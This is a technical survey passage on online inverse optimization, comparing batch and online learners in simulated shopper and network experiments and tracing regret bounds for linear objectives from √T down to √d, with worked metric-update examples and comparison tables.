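Dong and colleagues simulated 1,000 weeks of the shopper's purchases, with ten products to choose from and a budget of 40, and added an independent error between -0.25 and 0.25 to each recorded quantity. The learner was given the rate at which her interest in each product fell as she bought more of it. It had to infer how much she valued the first small amount of each product, as a number between 0 and 5. The researchers ran their online algorithm 100 times and a batch method 10 times.

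In the run shown in detail, the online learner's average loss settled at about 0.208, the variance of the noise. Its estimation errors were similar across all 100 runs. The online method was also far faster, according to a graph of the running times. The batch method failed even with ten decisions, which would require 110 binary variables, compared with 11 in an online update. The learner therefore could not compromise by refitting to the ten most recent purchases each week.

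Batch fitting with the prediction loss does not always fail this way. For shoppers with linear utility, Gupta and Zhang solved most of their batch problems with 100 price settings. Dong and colleagues compared the two methods on time but not accuracy, so their test doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the online learner loses.

The regret theorem would be of little use for this test even if its convexity condition held. The shopper's utility is almost linear in one product, which makes the strong convexity constant λ only 0.079. The theorem's step size is then about 0.04/√t, while the experiment used 5/√t. The theorem's bound on the average regret after 1,000 rounds is about 370, more than three times the largest possible loss in any single round.

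In another test, the learner knew the shopper's utility function and had to infer her budget, which could be anything from 0 to 100. Learning was much faster, which Dong and colleagues attribute to there being one unknown instead of ten. But this problem hardly needs inverse optimization, because the shopper spends her whole budget practically every week, and a learner could estimate it by averaging her recorded spending. Without a budget limit, she would buy half a unit of each product, so she has money left over only if the ten prices add up to less than 80. Their total averages 150 and falls below 80 about once in 60,000 weeks. After 1,000 weeks, the typical error of the estimate from average spending is about 0.23.

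The remaining test used a network with two producers and three consumers whose demands changed in every round. A planner chose two production levels and six flows of goods to minimize the total cost. The learner received these eight numbers with errors of up to 0.25 and had to infer the transport costs on two links, given only that they were between 1 and 10. Over 100 runs, the estimates approached the true costs quickly. In the run shown, the average loss settled at the noise variance, about 0.167. The transport costs are linear in the flows, so the objective is not strongly convex and the regret theorem does not apply to this test either. Dong and colleagues did not run a batch method on this problem.

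Dong and Zeng also report that online learning is much faster than batch learning on their problem with several objectives, again based on timings from 10 batch and 100 online runs.

### Three online learners and the same customers

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan compared three online learners, so the differences they found are not due to switching from batch to online learning. In their main test, a customer with a quadratic utility function chooses among 50 goods in each of 500 rounds. The learner knows the quadratic part and must infer the 50 linear coefficients, which are non-negative and sum to one. Prices vary between about 90 and 110, and the budget ranges from almost nothing to enough for one unit of every good. The researchers repeated the test with 50 randomly generated customers.

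One learner used Dong and colleagues' implicit update with the prediction loss. The other two used the simple loss, one with mirror descent and one with an implicit update. The researchers also replaced the single budget with ten resource constraints and, in separate runs, added noise to the records.

| Learner | Time for 500 rounds, one budget | Average regret, one budget | Average regret, ten constraints | One budget, large noise |
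|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, simple loss | 0.08 seconds | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Falls much more slowly |
| Implicit update, simple loss | 2.03 seconds | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero | Falls much more slowly |
| Implicit update, prediction loss | 146 seconds | Falls towards zero | Settles above zero | Seems not to converge |

The times are for one customer, but Chen and Kılınç-Karzan saw almost no variation between customers. With a single budget, the three learners' regret fell at similar rates, so the extra computing time for the prediction loss had no benefit. With ten constraints, the learner using the prediction loss did worse and took longer. The researchers attribute this to the prediction loss being nonconvex. Their explanation fits the analysis of kinks in the previous section, since ten constraints can produce many more kinks than one.

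They also tested yes-or-no purchases. Mirror descent again reduced the average regret at roughly the same rate as before. They could not run the implicit update with the prediction loss, because the KKT conditions do not certify optimality for yes-or-no decisions and they knew of no other tractable way to compute the update. Bärmann and colleagues had already shown that gradient methods can handle larger problems with whole-number decisions, using their simulated customer and 1,000 indivisible goods.

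In another test, the unknown weights multiplied the squares of the quantities. Mirror descent took 0.12 seconds and had clearly lower regret than the implicit update with the simple loss, which took 2.02 seconds.

### How much noise they can take

These tests used two noise levels. At the low level, the vector of errors in all 50 quantities was typically about 8% as long as the vector of true purchases. At the high level, it was about four times as long, so most of each record was error.

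All three learners still worked with small noise when the utility function was quadratic and the customer had one budget. With large noise, the predictions of the two learners that used the simple loss kept getting closer to the customer's true purchases, most clearly for mirror descent. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan had no theorem for noisy records, but the previous section's argument for strongly convex objectives explains the result. Noise with mean zero slows learning but does not bias it towards the wrong answer.

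Squaring a noisy record gives a value that is too large on average, but this bias cancels here because every good has the same noise variance. The error therefore adds the same amount to every component of the expected gradient, which does not affect a learner whose weights must sum to one. The bias would remain if some quantities were harder to measure than others. Even without it, both learners got worse as the noise grew, and the implicit update already had trouble when the noise was small.

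### What causes the speed-up

The two implicit learners in the table differ only in the loss, and the one with the simple loss was 72 times faster (2.03 seconds compared with 146). Batch methods show a similar gap. In the test by Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues with inconsistent data, fitting the suboptimality loss was 27 times faster than fitting the prediction loss.

Mirror descent was faster than the implicit update with the simple loss by another factor of 25, but this difference reflects the software more than the methods. That implicit update is just a projected gradient step, which a short routine that sorts the 50 numbers can compute exactly, but Chen and Kılınç-Karzan called a general-purpose solver in every round.

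How much computing time online learning saves depends on the loss, and with the prediction loss the saving is very large. Dong and colleagues kept the loss the same and replaced one integer program for all 1,000 decisions with 1,000 small ones. The speedup cannot be given as a single factor, because the batch method never finished at that scale and the gap widens with every new decision. However, the online learner is solving a series of easier problems rather than the batch problem itself, and when the loss is not convex, their solutions need not lead to the best overall θ.

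With a convex loss, the gain is smaller. Bärmann and colleagues point out that a batch learner can minimize the suboptimality loss by a subgradient method, which solves one forward problem per stored decision at each step. With 1,000 decisions and 100 steps, the batch learner solves 100,000 forward problems, while an online learner that goes through the data once solves 1,000. If the batch learner started from scratch after every new decision, it would solve about 50 million. But it could start from its previous estimate and take only a few steps each time, which would make the gap much smaller.

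A learner with stored data can also update its estimate in small steps, as an online learner does. Li and colleagues do this with their smoothed loss. On data sets of 920 to 3,640 Los Angeles travel times, their method took seconds, while the other methods took minutes or hours. One of the slower methods, which uses the variational-inequality loss, also solves a convex problem, so most of its extra time probably comes from solving one large program over all the data.

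None of these studies ran all four combinations of loss and update on the same problem, and their problem sizes and computers differ, so the factors should not be multiplied together. Still, the evidence suggests that online updating matters most with the prediction loss, where it can produce an answer when batch fitting cannot. Batch fitting is already practical with a convex loss, so online updating mainly saves the computation of refitting.

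### Batch and online updates on the same data

*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) compares batch and one-at-a-time versions of the same methods on the same data. A simulated agent chooses how many of each of 20 to 100 kinds of item to pack in a knapsack, but has a 20% chance of taking one fewer of each kind than is optimal. Each version received 20 decisions and could solve at most 4,000 forward problems. It succeeded if the weights it learned led, in all 20 cases, to a choice with at least as many of every item as the agent took.

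Two of the methods, the Online Newton Step and MetaGrad, are online algorithms that adapt their steps to past gradients. With the suboptimality loss, their batch versions succeeded on 0% and about 1% of the 250 data sets, and the versions that updated after each decision succeeded on at most 9%. Updating after each decision therefore made little difference when the learner fitted the agent's mistakes as if they were optimal choices.

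Switching to Kitaoka's new loss raised the success rate of a batch subgradient method from 3% to 90%. This loss compares the best feasible choice with the best one that matches or beats the agent's in every component. The test favors the new loss because success is defined as the outcome the loss is designed to achieve. It also counts forward problems instead of seconds, although some forward problems take much longer than others.

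### The methods side by side

The next table combines these results with the theory from earlier sections. "Mirror descent" includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights. The simple loss gives the same gradient steps as the suboptimality loss.

| Method and loss | Memory | Work per new decision | Guarantee | Accuracy in tests | Tolerance of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, prediction loss | All N pairs | Refit by integer program or grid search | Approaches θ_true if θ is identifiable and the solver finds the best fit | Best predictions with 1,000 decisions in Aswani and colleagues' tests | Good if errors average to zero and are independent of signals and choices |
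| Batch, suboptimality loss | All N pairs | Refit by convex program or gradient steps | Finds the best fit if the objective is linear in θ | Good in a smoothed version | Good if θ multiplies the decision itself and the rest of the objective is strictly convex; can be biased otherwise |
| Batch, KKT-residual loss | All N pairs | Refit by convex program | Finds an exact fit if there is one | Good with few decisions, often poor with many | Biased, even with unlimited data |
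| Implicit update, prediction loss | Current estimate | One integer program | Regret of order √T, but only if the loss is convex | Good with one budget, worse with ten constraints | Covered by the theorem, but did not seem to converge with large noise |
| Mirror descent, simple loss | Current estimate | One forward problem and one projection or rescaling | Regret of order √T; with exact records, this also limits the suboptimality loss and the shortfall | Regret fell towards zero in all noise-free tests | Slower, but predictions kept improving with a quadratic utility |

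Mirror descent usually spends most of its time solving the forward problem, since the projection is often simple. If the forward problem is a hard integer program, such as planning a delivery tour, the learner will be slow whichever update it uses.

Memory is rarely a reason to use an online method for a single customer. The shopper's 1,000 weeks of prices and purchases come to 20,000 numbers, or about 160 kilobytes. For ten million such customers, the full histories would take 1.6 terabytes, while the current estimates would take less than one gigabyte.

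### When a batch method is the better choice

Chan and colleagues present online learning as a way to handle forward models or data sets too large for the usual methods. Many data sets are smaller than that; Aswani and colleagues, for example, fitted their thermostat model to at most 1,000 records. A researcher who analyzes such data once has no new decisions to keep up with and can let a solver run overnight.

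Batch methods also tend to be more accurate on a small data set. In one version of the one-variable example, the cap is 3, θ_true = 2, and each record is 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. A batch learner that minimizes the suboptimality loss averages the records, so its typical error after 100 decisions is 0.05. An online learner that takes gradient steps of size 1/√t on the same loss has a typical error of about 0.12, because each new record still moves its estimate noticeably. Reporting the average of its estimates instead reduces the error to about 0.05.

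With steps of size 1/t, the online estimate would be exactly the average of the records, like the batch estimate. That choice would be risky in other problems because the steps add up to only about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, so a learner whose predictions are usually close to the observed decisions may never get far from a bad starting point. The batch estimate doesn't depend on a step size or on the order in which the decisions arrived.

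The case for batch fitting is strongest when the learner needs θ_true itself, because batch fitting with the prediction loss can be estimation consistent even if that loss is not convex in θ. The corresponding guarantee for the average of the online estimates holds only if the loss is convex, and noise can move the minimum of a convex loss away from θ_true.

A learner can also combine batch and online methods. Dong and colleagues tested the warm start described in the previous section, using a batch fit to 100 purchases, and the fit took negligible time. The warm-started learner had smaller errors in the early rounds than one that started from zero, but in the long run their estimates were very similar.

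## Linear objectives: how the guarantee improved from √T to √d

With a linear objective, the gradient methods of Bärmann and colleagues keep the cumulative shortfall over T rounds below a multiple of √T. This bound grows without limit, so the total shortfall may become arbitrarily large in a long enough run. Between 2021 and October 2026, researchers reduced the bound to a multiple of √d, where d is the number of unknown weights, so it no longer depends on the length of the run.

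### Why an optimal choice is so informative

All of these results concern the same setting. In each round t:

1. An opponent who knows the history picks a set of options, each a vector of d numbers with length at most 1.
2. The learner recommends one of them, x_t.
3. The expert chooses the option y_t that maximizes θ_trueᵀx, where θ_true has length 1, and the learner sees this choice.

The learner never observes the shortfall θ_trueᵀ(y_t − x_t), which is at most 2 in any round because any two options are at most 2 apart. If T is given in advance, gradient descent starting at θ = 0 has a cumulative shortfall of at most 2√T.

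In general online learning with linear losses, no method can guarantee regret of lower order than √T. Suppose an opponent flips a fair coin in every round to decide which of two actions wins a prize. No learner can expect to win more than half the prizes, but after T flips one action is usually ahead by about √T prizes, so the best fixed action in hindsight beats the learner by that order. The opponent cannot do this in inverse optimization, because every choice the expert makes must be the best one under the same θ_true.

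To see what this adds, write

q_t = (θ_true − θ_t)ᵀ(y_t − x_t),

which is the suboptimality loss plus the shortfall in round t. As in the proof for gradient descent, q_t is never negative when the expert is optimal. In the coin example, the corresponding quantity is negative about half the time. Sakaue and colleagues also draw a contrast with linear bandits, where the learner sees a noisy value of its own recommendation instead of the best option. No learner can guarantee a total loss below the order of d√T there.

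### Cutting away impossible objectives

As in the cook's problem, every choice rules out some objectives. A natural strategy is to track the set of objectives that remain and use a point in the middle of that set as the estimate.

*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) measures the remaining uncertainty by angles. If any two options are at most 1 apart, an estimate at an acute angle φ to θ_true can lead to regret of up to sin φ in one round. The safest estimate for a single round is therefore the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any remaining candidate.

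A learner that uses the circumcenter in every round can still lose a fixed amount each time. Suppose there are three unknown weights and the remaining directions, drawn flat, form a half-disc. The smallest circle around a half-disc has its center on the straight edge, so the estimate lies there. The opponent then offers two options whose comparison cuts the region almost along this edge. If θ_true is near the middle of the arc, the learner's choice is much worse than the expert's, but the expert's choice removes only a thin strip. The next estimate lies on the new straight edge, and the opponent can repeat this.

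Besbes and colleagues prevent this by enclosing the candidates in an ellipsoidal cone, whose center is well inside it. An opponent can then cause a large loss only by cutting away a substantial part of the cone. The learner skips the update when its recommendation was nearly optimal, since many small cuts could make the cone too thin. If the candidates lie in a narrow enough cone from the start, the bound is of order d² log T. Otherwise, the learner first works in a subspace and adds dimensions as the choices reveal them, and the bound is of order d⁴ log T.

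Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, turn the problem into a geometric game. After a wrong recommendation, the learner computes the unit vector

v_t = (y_t − x_t)/‖y_t − x_t‖.

Consider the plane through θ_t perpendicular to v_t. θ_true lies on the side that v_t points toward, at distance r_t = v_tᵀ(θ_true − θ_t) from the plane. Since q_t = ‖y_t − x_t‖r_t, the shortfall is at most 2r_t. The learner therefore only needs to keep the sum of these distances small. When the recommendation matches the expert's choice, there is no shortfall and the learner skips the round.

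Methods that search a region by cutting it with planes are standard in optimization, but they are designed to find one good point quickly and do not limit the losses from later points. A natural choice of point is the centroid, because any plane through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least 1/e, or 37%, of the volume on each side. But a region with very little volume can still be long in one direction, and the next loss can come from that direction.

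Gollapudi and colleagues therefore add a margin of width 1/T around the region and use the centroid of the enlarged region. In any round where the original region is wider than about 43d/T along v_t, the enlarged volume falls by at least 10%. That volume can never fall below the volume of a ball of radius 1/T, so there are at most on the order of d log T such rounds. The losses in all the other rounds add up to at most about 43d, so the total loss is of order d log T.

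Their other method has a bound that does not depend on T. It uses the center of the John ellipsoid, the largest ellipsoid inside the region. A cut through this point removes at least a fraction of order d^(−d) of the volume, for every margin at once. Gollapudi and colleagues can therefore count the losses separately at sizes 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Each time the size halves, the limit on the number of losses grows only slowly, so the total loss stays finite. But the bound is of order d^(2(d+1)), or about 10¹⁷³ for 50 weights, before constants. Gollapudi and colleagues had no matching lower bound, so the method may do far better.

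Both kinds of region take more constraints to describe as the rounds go by. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that a straightforward version of the centroid method takes at least about d⁵T³ operations per round.

### Newton steps instead of regions

Sakaue and colleagues obtained d log T without storing a region. They use the online Newton step, a gradient method that keeps a d × d matrix of the directions it has already received and takes shorter steps along them. They apply it to the loss

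−η(θ_t − θ)ᵀ(x_t − y_t) + η²[(θ_t − θ)ᵀ(x_t − y_t)]².

This loss is zero at θ_t and equals −ηq_t + η²q_t² at θ_true. The standard regret bound for the online Newton step then gives, for some constant C,

Σ_t (ηq_t − η²q_t²) ≤ C d log T.

Let B be an upper bound on q_t. Because q_t is between 0 and B, its square is at most Bq_t. With η = 1/(5B), each term on the left is therefore at least 4q_t/(25B), and

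Σ_t q_t ≤ 6.25 BC d log T.

The shortfall is part of q_t, so the same bound applies to it. If q_t could be negative, its squares could add up to B²T while q_t itself added up to almost zero, and the argument would fail.

Each round requires solving one forward problem, about d² operations for the matrix, and a projection that takes about d³ operations when the candidates form a ball. None of this work grows with T, so for a learner with a long history the method was a large practical improvement over the region methods, even though the bound was the same. Sakaue later removed the projection.

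### A vote at every level of accuracy

All the learners so far are proper, meaning that they fix an estimate of the objective before they see the options and then recommend the best option under that estimate. An improper learner may choose its recommendation in any way, so its choices may not fit any single objective. A medical resident who learns this way might know which treatment to recommend without being able to say what the attending physician is trying to achieve.

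The first bound that was free of T and polynomial in d came from an improper learner. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, covers the possible objectives with a finite grid and turns each grid point into a test, which accepts an option if it is close to optimal under that objective. The tests have weights, and the learner recommends the option that tests with the most total weight accept. After the expert chooses, the learner

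- deletes every test that rejects the expert's choice;
- doubles the weight of every test that accepts the expert's choice but rejects the recommendation.

The total weight never increases, because the recommendation has at least as much support as the expert's choice. A test based on a grid point close enough to θ_true is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the shortfall is larger than the grid's accuracy ε. This doubling can happen only about d log(1/ε) times.

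With a single grid, each of the other rounds could still lose about ε, for a total of up to Tε. The best choice of ε gives d log T again. Dewasurendra instead combines grids of accuracy ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on in one vote. The number of losses larger than 2⁻ʲ is then at most of order dj, and since the sum of j·2⁻ʲ is finite, the total shortfall is of order d.

The number of tests grows like T to a power proportional to d, so the general method is practical only for the smallest problems. Dewasurendra gives an exact polynomial-time version for cases where the unknown objective varies along a single curve, such as when it has two weights and the length of the weight vector is known.

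### One metric update by hand

*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a proper learner that achieves regret of order d and needs only about d² operations per round. Cogentic, an AI system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result from an initial prompt with no further human input.

The learner keeps a matrix H_t, called a metric, which starts as the identity and measures how much it has explored each direction. After a wrong recommendation it computes

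s_t = √(v_tᵀH_t⁻¹v_t),

H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t)v_tv_tᵀ,

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + αH_{t+1}⁻¹v_t,

with α = 1/(2√3 d) and τ = 1/(6d). For d = 2, these are about 0.144 and 0.083.

Suppose θ_true = (0.6, 0.8), and the options so far have tested only the first weight. The estimate is θ_t = (0.6, 0), and H_t = diag(4, 1). Raising the first entry from 1 to 4 takes roughly two dozen updates along the first direction. The opponent now offers (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8).

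- Under the estimate, the options are worth 0.36 and 0, so the learner recommends (0.6, 0). Their true values are 0.36 and 0.64, so the expert chooses (0, 0.8), and the shortfall is 0.28.
- The difference between them is v_t = (−0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. Multiplying by H_t⁻¹ divides the first component by 4 and gives (−0.15, 0.8).
- So s_t = √(0.09 + 0.64) ≈ 0.854, and τ/s_t ≈ 0.098. The diagonal of the new metric is about 4.035 and 1.062, and its other two entries are about −0.047.
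- Multiplying v_t by the inverse of the new metric gives about (−0.140, 0.747). After multiplication by α, the step is (−0.020, 0.108), and the new estimate is (0.580, 0.108).

A plain gradient step of size α would have been (−0.087, 0.115), moving the first weight, which was already right, about four times as far. The metric keeps that weight mostly unchanged while the learner corrects the other one. Learning is still gradual, and if the same two options kept coming back, the learner would get them wrong four more times.

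The proof follows the squared distance D_t² = (θ_t − θ_true)ᵀH_t(θ_t − θ_true), which falls from 0.64 to about 0.51 in this example. In general,

D_{t+1}² ≤ D_t² − αr_t + α²s_t².

Adding this up over all rounds limits the sum of the r_t, provided that the sum of the s_t² is also limited. For this, Cai and colleagues use the trace of H_t^(−1/2), the sum of its diagonal entries. It starts at d, never becomes negative, and falls by at least τs_t²/4 in each round. The s_t² therefore add up to at most 4d/τ = 24d², and

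α Σ_t r_t ≤ 1 + α² × 24d² = 3.

The sum of the r_t is at most 6√3 d, so the cumulative shortfall is at most 12√3 d, or about 20.8d.

Dividing by s_t in the metric update removes the log T. In one dimension, H_t is a single number h, and s_t² = 1/h. If the learner added τ to h every round, h would grow like t, and the sum of s_t² over T rounds would grow like log T. Adding τ/s_t instead makes h grow like t², because s_t shrinks over time, and the sum of s_t² then stays bounded.

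### Why no learner can do better than √d

A simple example, rescaled from one by Sakaue and colleagues, shows that every learner can lose at least √d in expectation. Let each weight in θ_true be 1/√d or −1/√d, with each sign chosen by an independent fair coin flip, so that θ_true has length 1. In round i, for i from 1 to d, the only options are e_i and −e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

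The expert chooses e_i if weight i is positive and −e_i if negative. Earlier choices revealed only the signs of other weights, so the learner has no information about this one and is wrong with probability ½. A mistake produces a shortfall of 2/√d, so the expected shortfall is 1/√d per round, or √d over d rounds. Later rounds cannot reduce this total, because no shortfall is negative. Since √d is the average over all sign patterns, at least one fixed pattern gives a total shortfall of at least √d. The argument also holds for improper and randomized learners.

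Telling the learner the size of each mistake would not help in this example, because the learner must guess each sign before getting any information about it. Cai and colleagues also show that, in the geometric game, a learner who saw r_t after each round could keep the sum of the r_t to at most √d.

### Reaching √d

Sakaue was the first to match the lower bound up to a constant, in September 2026. His learner also combines many levels of accuracy, but it replaces the tests with matrices that compare options using polynomials in the unknown weights. It solves a linear program to find the probability of recommending each option, then draws an option according to those probabilities.

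The saving comes mainly from the coarse levels. With 50 weights, Dewasurendra's proof allows for up to 12⁵⁰ tests at the coarsest level, while Sakaue's polynomials at that level form a space of only 316,251 dimensions. Each level adds a term to the bound that depends on the logarithm of the number of tests or dimensions. This term is largest at an accuracy of about 1/√d, where the logarithm is of order d, so the total is of order √d.

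However, the learner is improper, and the constant in the bound is 2²¹, or about two million. Sakaue proves that every round finishes but gives no polynomial bound on the computing time. He asked whether a polynomial-time method could achieve the same rate.

Gupta and colleagues answered yes in October 2026 with a deterministic, proper learner whose cumulative shortfall is below 13√d. Another AI system, Colosseum, built on Gemini 4, found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified all the results. The method is similar to Cai and colleagues', except that the learner later removes some of its changes to the metric.

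#### What a permanent change costs

Changing the metric along v_t gives more weight to the remaining error in that direction. In Cai and colleagues' method, this permanently adds (τ/s_t)r_t² to the squared distance. To keep this increase smaller than the progress from the step, τ can be at most about as large as α. The proof also requires α² × 4d/τ to stay below a constant. Together these conditions limit α to the order 1/d. Since the bound on the shortfall is proportional to 1/α, it is of order d.

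A much larger change to the metric, with weight 1/(8s_t²) instead of τ/s_t, would remove the small τ from the second condition and allow a step size of order 1/√d. But if these changes were permanent, the estimate could stop short of θ_true. Suppose θ_true = e₁ and every comparison points along e₁. The metric in this direction would grow by a factor of 9/8 each round, so the steps would shrink by the same factor. With Gupta and colleagues' step size of α = 1/(3√d), the steps would total at most 9α = 3/√d. For d = 50 this is 0.42, so the estimate would never reach θ_true, and r_t would be at least 0.58 in every round.

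#### What removing it gives back

In Gupta and colleagues' method, the change from round t applies only while the estimate is within 4αs_t² of θ_{t+1} along v_t. When the estimate reaches the edge of this range, the learner removes the change and continues in the direction determined by the new metric.

Let a = v_tᵀ(θ_true − θ_{t+1}) be the error along v_t when the learner makes the change, and let Δ be how far the estimate has moved along v_t when the learner removes it. With γ = 1/(8s_t²), making the change adds γa² to the squared distance, and removing it subtracts γ(a − Δ)². The net increase is

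γ[a² − (a − Δ)²] = γ(2aΔ − Δ²).

The a² cancels, leaving a quantity that grows only in proportion to the error. The learner removes the change exactly at the edge of its range, so the net increase is at most αr_t − α²s_t². The step in round t changes the squared distance by at most −2αr_t + α²s_t². Adding the two bounds shows that the squared distance falls by at least αr_t.

A change that is still in force at the end can leave an extra (9/8)α²s_t². The s_t² for these changes add up to at most 9d, by an argument like the one above with the trace of H⁻¹. Since α² = 1/(9d),

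α Σ_t r_t ≤ 1 + (9/8)α² × 9d = 17/8.

Dividing by α gives a bound of 6.375√d on the sum of the r_t, and so a bound of 12.75√d on the cumulative shortfall. The larger step size reduces the bound by a factor of √d.

The learner must store the changes that are in force, so its work grows with time and averages about d² + Td operations per round. A variant that skips very small changes averages about d² log T operations per round and has almost the same bound. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a bound of order √d is possible with work per round that does not depend on T.

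In November 2026, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue) extended the idea of removing changes so that it covers online learning with any convex loss. For inverse optimization, the bound is again of order √d, plus an extra term for imperfect experts. If the learner knows that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the bound is only of order log d.

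### The bounds compared

The first table leaves out constant factors. The last column does not include solving the forward problem, which every method must do at least once per round.

| Method | Bound on cumulative shortfall | Proper? | Other work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √T | Yes | d |
| Ellipsoidal cones | d⁴ log T | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
| Centroid with a margin | d log T | Yes | About d⁵T³ |
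| John ellipsoid | d^(2(d+1)) | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
| Online Newton step | d log T | Yes | d² plus a projection |
| Vote at many levels | d | No | T to a power proportional to d |
| Metric with permanent changes | d | Yes | d² |
| Polynomial matrices | √d in expectation | No | No polynomial limit known |
| Metric with removable changes | √d | Yes | d² + Td on average |

For 50 unknown weights, the bounds with explicit constants are:

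| Method | T = 1,000 | T = 1 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 63 | 2,000 | 63,246 |
| Vote at many levels | 464 | 464 | 464 |
| Metric with permanent changes | 1,039 | 1,039 | 1,039 |
| Polynomial matrices | 14.8 million | 14.8 million | 14.8 million |
| Metric with removable changes | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Lower bound for any learner | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Gradient descent has the best guarantee for about the first 2,000 rounds, and then the metric with removable changes is better. The metric with permanent changes becomes better than gradient descent only after 270,000 rounds, and the polynomial matrices only after about 55 trillion. A shopper who visits a store weekly makes about 1,000 purchases in 19 years, so for a single shopper with 50 unknown weights, the newer theory does not improve on the guarantee from 2017. The newer theory matters more for a system that handles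 thousands of decisions a day from people with the same objective.

The bounds of order d log T have no explicit constants. With a constant of 1 and d = 50, d log T would be 345 after 1,000 rounds and 1,036 after a billion, so replacing log T by a constant matters less in practice than replacing d by √d.

These guarantees are for the worst case, and the methods can rank differently in typical cases. With a constant of 1, Besbes and colleagues' bound of d⁴ log T would be 43 million after 1,000 rounds, although no learner can lose more than 2,000 in that time. Yet in their simulations of customers who choose products within a budget, their algorithms beat gradient descent and multiplicative weights in every instance.

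### Options with special structure

Some earlier finite bounds rely on extra assumptions. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya assume that an option's shortfall is at least a fixed multiple of its distance from the best option, which excludes near-ties between very different options. Oki and Sakaue prove a bound of order d log d when the options are M-convex, a discrete form of convexity. The spanning trees of a network are an example, since one can turn any tree into any other by swapping one link at a time.

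The newer bounds limit the total shortfall for these sets of options too, but by themselves they don't limit the number of mistakes, since a learner could make infinitely many mistakes of shrinking size. Kitaoka's *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) limits both for whole-number decisions, assuming that the best option always wins by some minimum margin. For the gradient-descent version, the limit on mistakes is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. With a margin, the newer bounds limit the number of mistakes too. For example, if each mistake adds at least 0.1 to the total shortfall, Gupta and colleagues' learner makes at most 901 mistakes with 50 weights.

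### Linear utility and parameter error

All of these theorems assume that utility is linear in the unknown weights and that the learner knows the available options, so they do not cover problems with hidden constraints or with unknown weights that multiply one another.

The proper methods based on the geometric game don't require the utility to be linear in the decision. The expert can maximize θ_trueᵀx − h(x), provided the learner knows h and includes it when choosing a recommendation. The suboptimality loss and the shortfall still add up to q_t, as they did for the simple loss, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bounds of order d and √d therefore still hold, and they apply to the one-variable example from earlier sections once we scale its numbers to the required lengths.

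Like the earlier regret bounds, these bounds on the shortfall do not imply that the estimate approaches θ_true. Gupta and colleagues' proof bounds the distance between the two by √(17/8) ≈ 1.46, but the distance is only 1 at the start, when the estimate is zero. Cai and colleagues' method never moves the estimate in directions that the comparisons have not tested.

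## Decision makers who err and data that are corrupted

The bounds of order d and √d assume that in every round the expert's choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. This assumption can fail because people make mistakes and records contain errors, and how much of the guarantee remains depends on what went wrong.

### Five things that can go wrong

Measurement noise corrupts the record of a good decision, as when a homeowner sets 72 degrees and the sensor stores 73. If such errors average to zero and are independent of the signal and the decision, batch fitting with the prediction loss still recovers θ_true when it is identifiable. The shortfall bounds for linear objectives no longer apply, because a recorded option may be infeasible or worse than the recommendation.

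Bounded rationality means that the choice itself is suboptimal, as when a hurried shopper takes a good basket instead of the best one. Li and colleagues put experts' mistakes into the same mean-zero noise term as measurement errors. The mean-zero assumption often fails near a constraint, where errors can go only one way. The proof of the √T bound for gradient descent works for any feasible choice, but the bound is then weaker because it limits the shortfall relative to what the shopper bought, not the best she could have bought.

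The model can also be wrong, for example if the shopper cares about how heavy her bag is but the learner's utility function leaves out weight. Then there is no θ_true to recover, but risk consistency and regret against the best fixed θ still make sense.

Preferences also change. A viewer who watched crime dramas for years may switch to comedies. The choices in each period are optimal for a different θ, and the best fixed θ may fit neither period.

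Finally, a shopper who knows that the store raises the price of whatever she seems to love may buy less coffee than she wants. If she always buys what is optimal for an invented utility function, purchase data alone cannot show that she is doing this, and every guarantee holds for the invented function rather than her true one. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan assume that the person has no reason to mislead the learner, which fits a streaming service whose users benefit when it learns their tastes. They cite separate work that treats the learner and a strategic person as players in a game.

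### Where the simple-loss argument breaks

At the learner's own estimate, the simple loss always equals the suboptimality loss plus the estimate loss. To turn those two losses into regrets, we subtract from each total the smallest total that any fixed θ achieves:

R_sub + R_est = Σ_t ℓ_sim(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ_t ℓ_sub(θ) − min over θ of Σ_t ℓ_est(θ).

If all the observed decisions are optimal, both minima are zero, which gives the earlier guarantee. If the decisions are feasible but suboptimal, the first minimum is still at least zero, but the second is negative. It equals −Δ_T, where Δ_T is the total true utility the person lost by not making the decisions that are optimal under θ_true. The bound on the two regrets therefore grows by Δ_T.

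Chen and Kılınç-Karzan conclude in an appendix that the original bound still holds when mistakes are feasible, but their proof adds the last minimum where it should subtract it. The one-variable example contradicts their conclusion. Suppose θ_true = 2 and the cap is 3, but the person takes 1 every day out of habit. The candidates run from 0 to 3, and the learner starts at 0 and each day moves halfway from its prediction to the recorded decision. Its estimates approach 1, and its regret in simple loss never exceeds 16/3. Yet its regret in estimate loss grows by about ½ per day, because taking 1 gives half a unit less utility than taking 2.

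The comparison with the person's own behaviour still holds. The suboptimality loss of a feasible decision is never negative, so the total estimate loss is at most the regret in simple loss, and the recommendations are about as good on average as what the person did. This guarantee can fail when recorded decisions are infeasible, because the suboptimality loss can then be negative. For example, if the cap is 1, a faulty meter shows 2, and the learner's estimate is 4, the suboptimality loss is −2.5 and the estimate loss is 0.5, so the simple loss is −2.

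Another inequality in the same appendix holds for any records and separates harmless errors from harmful ones. Write x*_t for the person's best decision in round t, and measure the suboptimality loss at x*_t instead of at the record. Its total is at most

R_sub + Σ_t (θ_true − θ_t)ᵀ(c(y_t) − c(x*_t)).

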